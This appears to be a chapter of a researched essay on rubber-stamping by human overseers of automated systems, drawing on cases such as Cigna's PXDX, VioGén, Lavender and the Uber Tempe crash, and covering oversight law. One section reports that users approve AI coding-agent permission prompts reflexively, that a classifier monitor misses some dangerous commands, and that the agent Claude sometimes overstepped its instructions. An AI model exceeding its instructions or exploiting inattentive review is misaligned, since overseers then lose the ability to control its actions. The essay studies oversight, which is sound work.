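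The best evidence against the link comes from a factory inspection task. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), researchers in Berlin had 42 students search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half of the final group worked essentially alone while a robot inspected other boards, and the rest checked boards that the robot had supposedly inspected first. The images were blurred except in a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of boards but missed five in the last.

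The students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for the students who worked alone. Yet the two groups searched about equally large areas of the boards for about as long, and did not differ significantly in how responsible they said they felt. The researchers suspect that the students who followed the robot kept moving the square but took in less of what they saw. That would fit neither of Jovchevski and colleagues' two kinds of automation bias, because these students looked at the evidence but did not notice what it showed.

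This suggests that people can miss a machine's errors without feeling less responsible, but the study was small. With about 20 people in each group and a single question about responsibility, it could have detected only a large difference in how responsible they felt. The evidence for a difference in defects is also weak, because the difference appears to be significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for worse performance with the robot.

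A related experiment found no clear drop in performance. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for a hidden letter. Some of them saw marks supposedly made by a very reliable human partner. When the marks stopped, these people found an average of 3.05 of nine targets, compared with 3.21 for people who worked alone. In an earlier experiment where people had several tasks at once, second checkers had cut their effort considerably. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in that experiment may explain why the results differed, which fits the research on complacency.

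The evidence that feeling less responsible makes people miss more errors is very weak. None of these experiments changed only how responsible people felt and then counted the errors they missed. Experiments that make people accountable come closer, but they also give people a reason to protect themselves. A proper test would give reviewers the same software, files and time, vary only their sense of responsibility, and count how many known errors they catch. It would have to be large, because at an error rate of 1% a reviewer sees only ten errors in 1,000 files. Researchers could plant more errors, but reviewers would probably catch a larger share of them simply because errors were no longer rare.

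## How human review turns into rubber-stamping

The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot at least looked at the boards. Other overseers rubber-stamp, which means they approve recommendations without an examination that could have changed the decision. A claims reviewer can rubber-stamp a denial that happens to be correct. She can also spend two minutes checking the patient's name and policy number and still be rubber-stamping, if she never finds out why the doctor asked for the scan.

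### From recommendation to signature

When a claims reviewer approves a denial that the software recommended, the system sends the letter and records her name, the time and the decision. She should first check the software's reason against the patient's file, but the record looks much the same if she doesn't.

A reviewer's workload may force her to skip files. If a file takes four minutes to read and she has to clear sixty cases an hour, she can read at most fifteen of the files. But extra time wouldn't help if her screen had no link to the file or if the file lacked the doctor's letter.

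Disagreeing with a system also tends to take more work than agreeing with it. Approval takes one click, while an override might need a written explanation and a manager's signature, and the reviewer falls behind her quota while she gets them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure, productivity targets and hierarchy can make it rational for officials to accept what a system recommends. If he is right, telling staff to be more careful won't fix the problem if their employer leaves the targets alone.

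A reviewer also rarely learns that she approved a wrongful denial. Managers may notice a mistaken override because it costs the insurer money, but a mistaken denial is usually discovered only if the patient appeals. According to PBS News Hour, US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, a reviewer who approved 500 wrongful denials would expect to hear about one. Patients with a good case probably appeal more often, but she could still work for years thinking the software is almost never wrong.

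### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. Four very different reviewers could produce nearly the same approval rate.

| Reviewer | Recommendations approved | Wrong ones caught | Right ones overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9,800 (98%) | 200 | 0 |
| Catches half the errors | 9,900 (99%) | 100 | 0 |
| Approves everything unread | 10,000 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
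| Rejects 200 at random | 9,800 (98%) | About 4 | About 196 |

If an automated system errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error rejects 2% of its decisions, while one who approves everything rejects none. A reviewer who rejects 2% of decisions at random has the same rejection rate as the perfect reviewer, but she misses nearly all the system's errors and adds nearly as many new errors as the system made.

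An approval rate is more useful when someone knows the software's error rate from another source. If 200 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer rejects only 50, she must have missed at least 150 errors. But an insurer that relies on its reviewers to find errors has no other source, and it may even count their approvals as proof that the software is accurate.

### Doctors who signed in batches

In the best-documented insurance case, internal records show how little time reviewers spent on each decision. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm flagged claims in which the test or treatment wasn't on the company's list for that diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.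 One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, so even a doctor who wanted to go slowly would have had almost nothing to examine. ProPublica gives no override rate, but the doctors probably had little basis for an override.

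Cigna had little financial reason to conduct real reviews. Former executives said that the usual process for a denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for cheap tests had been less expensive than denying them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. At about $135 saved per denial, conventional reviews would probably have cost more than the denials saved.

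Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. It also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed was a doctor. Cigna refused him a second time, and seven months passed after his $350 blood test before an outside reviewer decided it had been medically necessary. His case shows that the system made mistakes, but not how many. Even if most of the other denials were correct under Cigna's rules, the doctors were still rubber-stamping them.

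Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The imagined reviewer's denials can stop a patient from having a scan, so the difference matters, but Cigna's patients could still face an unexpected bill.

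### A risk score for victims of domestic violence

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a domestic violence victim will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers may overrule it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation that appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Spain had 92,000 active cases at the time, and the software had rated 83% of the women as being at little risk.

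The 95% figure may be old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same number to a 2014 study, and Spanish officials gave it to the Times a decade later. Perhaps officers' behaviour has hardly changed, or people have kept repeating a convenient number.

The 95% figure may reflect officers agreeing with the score because it seemed right, and officers also supply the answers that produce it. An officer who is worried about a woman can answer a doubtful question in the way that indicates more risk, then accept the higher score. The statistics would count this as agreement, although the officer's judgement had changed the result. The organisation Eticas therefore goes too far in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* when it concludes from the figure that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

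The cases in the investigation suggest that the problem often began before the score appeared. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported her husband for beating her, and VioGén rated her risk as low. He killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours told the Times that the police hadn't interviewed them. The police also hadn't spoken to staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. An officer who carefully checked the completed questionnaire against the score would still have lacked this information.

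In 2016 police interviewed another woman, Stefany González Escarraman, for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge then refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge was supposed to be an additional safeguard, but he relied partly on the same score as the police.

No published figures show how long officers spend on each review, but their caseloads are heavy. A police union said one officer works with more than 100 victims in some places, and a commander in Seville said about 20 new cases arrive each day. The commander also thought VioGén was the best system of its kind in the world. An officer with 100 cases has to put some women ahead of others, and without a score would have to do it by instinct.

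The Times found that 55 of 98 women who were later killed (56%) had received a negligible or low score. Among active cases, 83% were rated at little risk, so the scores do seem to contain some information about who is in danger. The comparison is rough because the deaths came from reports published between 2010 and 2022, while the 83% is from a single later date. It also doesn't show how many deaths a more thorough review would have prevented.

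Spain's Interior Ministry said that homicides are too rare to predict accurately, and that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%, though other changes since 2007 could have contributed. The ministry dismissed the Eticas audit for relying on 31 interviews when police had made more than five million assessments, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That criticism of the interviews is fair, but it doesn't affect the 95% figure. *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that the government announced significant updates to the programme in January 2025.

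### Fixed answers at the Polish job centre

Poland's job centres used a scoring system for unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. According to GISWatch, the system scored each piece of data from 0 to 8. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Jędrzej Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

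The interview itself limited the clerk's judgement. For a seemingly open-ended question about the main obstacle to returning to work, she had to pick from 22 set answers. If someone had lost a job through illness, then fallen into debt and lost the car they needed for work, the clerk would have to choose one of these as the main obstacle. If she later reviewed the profile using only what was on the screen, she would find that it followed correctly from the answers.

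Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut large numbers of unemployed people out of employment programmes, and that they had no right to appeal. Cigna's patients could at least appeal, though few did. Without appeals, a job centre would have had to look for its own mistakes, and a clerk who accepted every profile would seldom have had to defend one.

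### Seconds for each target in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched certain characteristics, and people with high scores became potential targets for assassination. At one point the list reportedly contained up to 37,000 people. Intelligence officers said the military knew the system was only 90% accurate, yet they said they spent only seconds reviewing each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

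If the error rate was the same across the list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking that a target was male could reveal that the system had picked out a woman by mistake, but it couldn't distinguish a militant from a male civilian. So the officers' check couldn't have caught most of the likely errors.

*Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, published in The Conversation, reports that one source told +972 he would spend 20 seconds on each target, as a "rubber stamp". At that speed, one person could get through the list of 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Thirty analysts could have spent ten minutes on each name if they had each worked about the same number of hours, or roughly five working weeks. Ten minutes may not be enough to establish who someone is, and trained analysts may have been scarce. But if the sources are right, the lack of time resulted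 at least partly from decisions about staffing and pace. The sources attributed the short checks to the length of the list and the low importance of most people on it.

The military disputes this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The Independent's *Israel reportedly used 'Lavender' AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets* quotes the military as saying that such systems are "merely tools for analysts". The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Records of how long each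 check took and what evidence the analyst opened would help settle the dispute.

Some of the most important decisions did not depend on how carefully anyone read the list. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* reports that the army used unguided bombs because it didn't want to use expensive ones on what an officer called "garbage targets". Checking each name more carefully might have removed some people from the list, but it wouldn't have made the bombs that struck the others more precise.

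### What the reviewers felt

These cases are much better evidence about organisations than about whether the people who signed felt responsible. At Cigna, the doctors' screen contained no patient records, and managers tracked speed. Even doctors who felt fully responsible for every patient couldn't have reviewed claims properly within that system, though they could have refused to sign, complained or resigned. The rubber-stamping therefore doesn't show that Cigna's doctors had stopped caring.

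Some of them evidently hadn't. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients, and one described working with it as very frustrating. Since they were willing to talk to reporters, they may have been unusually troubled, and their colleagues may have signed with no discomfort. Nobody seems to have systematically asked the doctors how they felt.

Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on Spain's VioGén system, said the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing the situation. This is very close to Cummings's idea of a moral buffer, but it is an expert's interpretation, and the investigation did not measure how responsible officers felt. The police union's explanation was that officers were overwhelmed.

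A loss of felt responsibility could also result from rubber-stamping. Someone who has signed 60,000 denials in a month has a strong motive to believe that the real decision was made elsewhere. At Cigna she would have been partly right, because she had little influence over which claims the algorithm flagged. But she knew she was signing letters about medical necessity without seeing any medical records, and she could have objected.

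### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI agents often oversee them too. A coding agent such as Claude Code may show the user a permission prompt before it runs a command that could change something. The user is usually protecting her own work, so she has more to lose from a careless click than a claims reviewer does. Even so, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts early in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

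Most of the commands were probably harmless, so good reviewers would also have approved most of them. Anthropic suspects that many users click reflexively. Part of its evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That shows users are willing to say no, but a user might reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and she is less likely to have a preference about a command to run the tests.

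Users' own descriptions are more persuasive. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. Only three of the 16 people studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. These accounts point to habit, fatigue and hurry. People who click for those reasons may still think any damage would be their fault.

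The prompts are often hard to judge anyway. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of them show a raw command on a single line, which may start a script without showing what the script will do. A person can study such a prompt for a minute and still approve it without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, with some overlap, the prompt had not given them enough information.

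Experienced Claude Code users let it run without approval more often than new users do, and this may be partly warranted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, people have less reason to intervene. More worryingly, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

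The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding task, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. But the drop is large, and it fits what practitioners say about themselves.

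The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than ordinary users. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, though they didn't know what the test was about. The exact percentage may not carry over to real work, but even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

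Anthropic has responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. A separate AI model, called a classifier, now checks each action that permission rules haven't settled and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude then looks for a safer approach or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

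In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding these reviewers to the classifier would have made almost no difference. However, Anthropic was testing its own product against people who were barely paying attention. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic accepted that the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

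Developers have found other ways to ask less often. One is a sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent can act without permission because it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox works only if someone has set up its boundaries correctly. Other tools let users grant permission for a whole session, which saves clicks but lets one hasty approval cover much more.

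Some tools ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users were not correspondingly better at stopping problematic actions once they became visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

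Approving a plan can also become a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who assumes this could read every plan closely and still miss when the agent departed from one.

Human involvement can still be worthwhile. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people and agents together performed better than agents alone. In such systems, people can contribute their own knowledge and preferences, which is a much better use of their attention than repeatedly approving routine commands.

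### Finding out with planted errors

The testers' 13.6% is far more informative than the users' 97%, because the vendor knew which command was dangerous. An insurer could measure its reviewer in the same way by adding mistaken denials to her ordinary cases, each with a file that reveals the mistake. If it added 50 and she caught ten, her estimated catch rate would be 20%.

With only 50 errors, chance could have made her look better or worse than she is. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values:

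(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.2, n is the number of planted errors, 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 11% to 33%. If the software makes 200 real errors in 10,000 cases, she would catch about 40 of them at her estimated rate, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 66. She is clearly missing most of the errors, but it is much less clear that she is twice as good as a colleague who caught five planted errors.

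Planting 200 errors would halve the width of the interval, but making errors more common could raise her catch rate. The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If the insurer plants obvious mistakes while the software makes subtle ones, her catch rate for real errors could be far below 11%, and the formula does not account for this.

The formula also assumes that every error has the same chance of being caught, independent of the others. Suppose the insurer gives five planted errors to each of ten reviewers and they catch ten in total. Each reviewer may have caught one, or two reviewers may have caught all five of theirs while the other eight caught none. The overall rate is 20% either way, but in the second case most of the reviewers provide no protection, and whether an error in a patient's file is caught depends on who reviews it.

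A reviewer who catches few errors may or may not be rubber-stamping. Suppose an insurer tests a reviewer with 50 files that each contain an error, and she catches ten. If she approves 99% of her ordinary cases, someone rejecting files at random at the same rate would catch an average of only 0.5 errors, so ten catches are good evidence that she examines at least some cases. The insurer could learn more by checking which files she opened. If she opened only 12 of the 50, she is good at spotting errors but opens too few files. If she opened all 50, telling her to open more files wouldn't help.

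## Who is blamed, and what the law asks of a human reviewer

If an insurer never tests its reviewer with planted errors, it may discover the errors she misses only after a patient has been harmed. The patient, the press and perhaps a court will then decide whom to blame, and they may not care how responsible she felt when she pressed "approve".

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology, because people conclude that the operator was at fault and the technology worked.

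One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. As the aircraft's angle became more extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

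Elish thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because the blame follows from how the system divides the work. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be counted as having malfunctioned. But operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose, and the press blamed the computer.

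A moral buffer makes an overseer's part in a harm seem smaller to her. A moral crumple zone does roughly the reverse, by making her part seem larger to everyone else. Both can affect the same person. For example, a reviewer could sincerely believe that the system had denied the scan, then find her name on the letter and the insurer calling the denial her decision.

### The safety driver in Tempe

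On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the most detailed account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

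The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the force of an impact, and relied on Vasquez to act.

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty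 to endangerment* (2023).

Uber had removed several safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably.

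About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, and although supervisors rarely watched the footage, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore had reason to know that driver inattention was a problem. After the crash, it brought back the second person, kept Volvo's braking on and installed a camera that sounded an alert when a driver looked away.

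The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, but prosecutors had to decide whether to charge anyone. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. In a letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Meyer (2019) reports that the company had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

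Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she'd had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

Elish discussed this case before the NTSB's final report and the guilty plea, and it only partly fits her idea. Vasquez had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She deserved some of the blame, but the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done little to prevent. Uber's choices left one bored person as the last safeguard, and she was the only one convicted.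 The case doesn't show whether she felt responsible while the car was driving, so it is evidence about blame but not about moral buffering.

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public would also blame the driver. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a partly automated car that suddenly asked its driver to take over and then crashed. Depending on the story, the driver was paying full attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

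Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they didn't blame him less for it or shift any blame to the manufacturer. This makes sense for a driver who chose to read the news, since he had made himself less able to respond. It is harder to justify for the daydreamer, who was blamed about as much. The driver who had been paying full attention was blamed only about 10 points less. Beckers and colleagues also found that the length of the distraction made no significant difference, but that comparison is weak because the "long" daydream lasts only a few seconds in their published description.

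Whether people blame a human more than a machine depends on which cases are compared. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made a mistake, people blamed the automated driver less than the human. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. Perhaps a machine attracts less blame when a human next to it could have intervened.

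Observers may also blame the overseer less once they think about other people involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to a story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but barely changed their ratings of the AI. The developer had either ignored safety evaluation results for profit or never run any evaluations, and participants judged the developer about the same in either case. A newspaper that leaves out the company could therefore increase the blame placed on the person at the controls.

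MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports experiments in which people held a biased decision-maker less responsible if she had received input from an AI. The reduction was about as large as for advice from a human. The scenarios involved courts, hiring, admissions and health care. This result can be consistent with the idea of a crumple zone, because it compares a person who had advice with a person who had none. She could get less blame than if she had acted alone and still get far more than the AI or its developer. The claims reviewer both receives advice and has the job of stopping the machine's mistakes.

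### Reassurance without better decisions

Human overseers can make an automated system more acceptable even if they rarely improve it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by researchers in the field, finds strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI in high-risk decisions when a human is involved. People may expect the overseer to catch mistakes, consider their circumstances or explain the result. The review finds much less evidence that overseers do these things. There are some promising examples, but people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

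*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a similar conflict in a single experiment. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American teenagers had scored on a maths test. They could get a prediction from an algorithm or another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the prediction unchanged, while others could adjust it.

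Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its prediction, and seven percentage points more often when they could. Being able to adjust it also raised their average confidence in the predictions they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100. Yet their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were least likely to change the ones with the largest errors. Most still thought a human should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions.

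These participants had no experience with American schools and received no feedback, so an experienced claims reviewer might do better. The study also measured whether people would use an algorithm themselves, not whether patients trust an insurer that uses one. But together with the research on public attitudes, the study makes it plausible that an overseer can win acceptance for a system without making it safer. An overseer can also pass on the system's errors. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI, and wrong advice distorted their judgments.

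### What the rules require

A law on human oversight can require that a reviewer be present, that she have the power to change the outcome, that she be competent, or that her review produce good results.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, law enforcement and health care. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including the ability to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

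Article 14 names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the wrong instructions despite a warning. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires two people to confirm each match separately, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

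These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, neither article binds anyone yet in December 2026. Even when they apply, they may not cover a private insurer's claims software, because the Act's list of high-risk uses mentions health insurance pricing but not the review of individual claims.

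Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

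The word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid, since an employer could add someone just to click "approve". Guidelines from European data protection authorities partly close that loophole by requiring the review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, Article 22's requirements might not have applied to either company.

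The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not directly settle cases where an insurer's reviewer follows the insurer's own software. But it weakens the defence that a human formally made the decision. A court would still have to determine how strongly the person relied on the score, and a high approval rate alone would not be enough to show this.

In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with looser rules. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, such as human intervention when the person affected asks for it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't list what else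 makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can specify in regulations that particular arrangements do or don't qualify.

For sensitive data, including health information, the British rules are stricter and prohibit solely automated significant decisions unless an exception applies. A British health insurer would therefore have a strong incentive to show that its reviewer's involvement was meaningful. The wording of the test leaves unclear whether two minutes with the file would be enough.

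The US Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, contrary to the common belief that it requires a human to approve every attack. Many of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

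The directive also requires training, realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. These might have helped the Patriot operators who had ten seconds and a confusing display. But the directive covers weapon systems, so software that only drafts a list of targets for an officer may fall outside it.

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review how their tools perform.

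This rule is more specific than the other four about what a reviewer has to look at. A doctor who signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, as former employees said happened at Cigna, would violate it even if every denial was correct. However, the rule doesn't cover the many Americans whose employers pay for their care directly, because federal law governs those plans.

| Rule | Presence | Power | Competence | Results |
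|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversight must be "effective", with no set measure |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, in the guidelines | Yes, in the guidelines | No |
| UK Act | Usually only on request; for sensitive data, required unless an exception applies | Only implied by "meaningful" | Only implied by "meaningful" | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not for each attack | Yes | Yes, through training | Tests of the weapon before use |
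| California's SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reviews of the tool, not of the reviewer |

None of these rules requires an organisation to show how many of the machine's errors its reviewers catch. A reviewer could have the right licence, full authority and the file open, and still miss most of the errors. In-Mind calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" for a similar reason. The tests of power and competence are still worth having, because a reviewer without either could hardly catch anything.

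### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued that all three approaches depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests they do badly.

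Green's second argument is that the rules are harmful as well as ineffective, because they make flawed systems look legitimate. Suppose a city wants to use a risk score that often makes serious mistakes. When critics object, the city promises that an official will make every final decision. That settles the objection, and the city adopts a system it might otherwise have rejected, even though the score is no more accurate than before.

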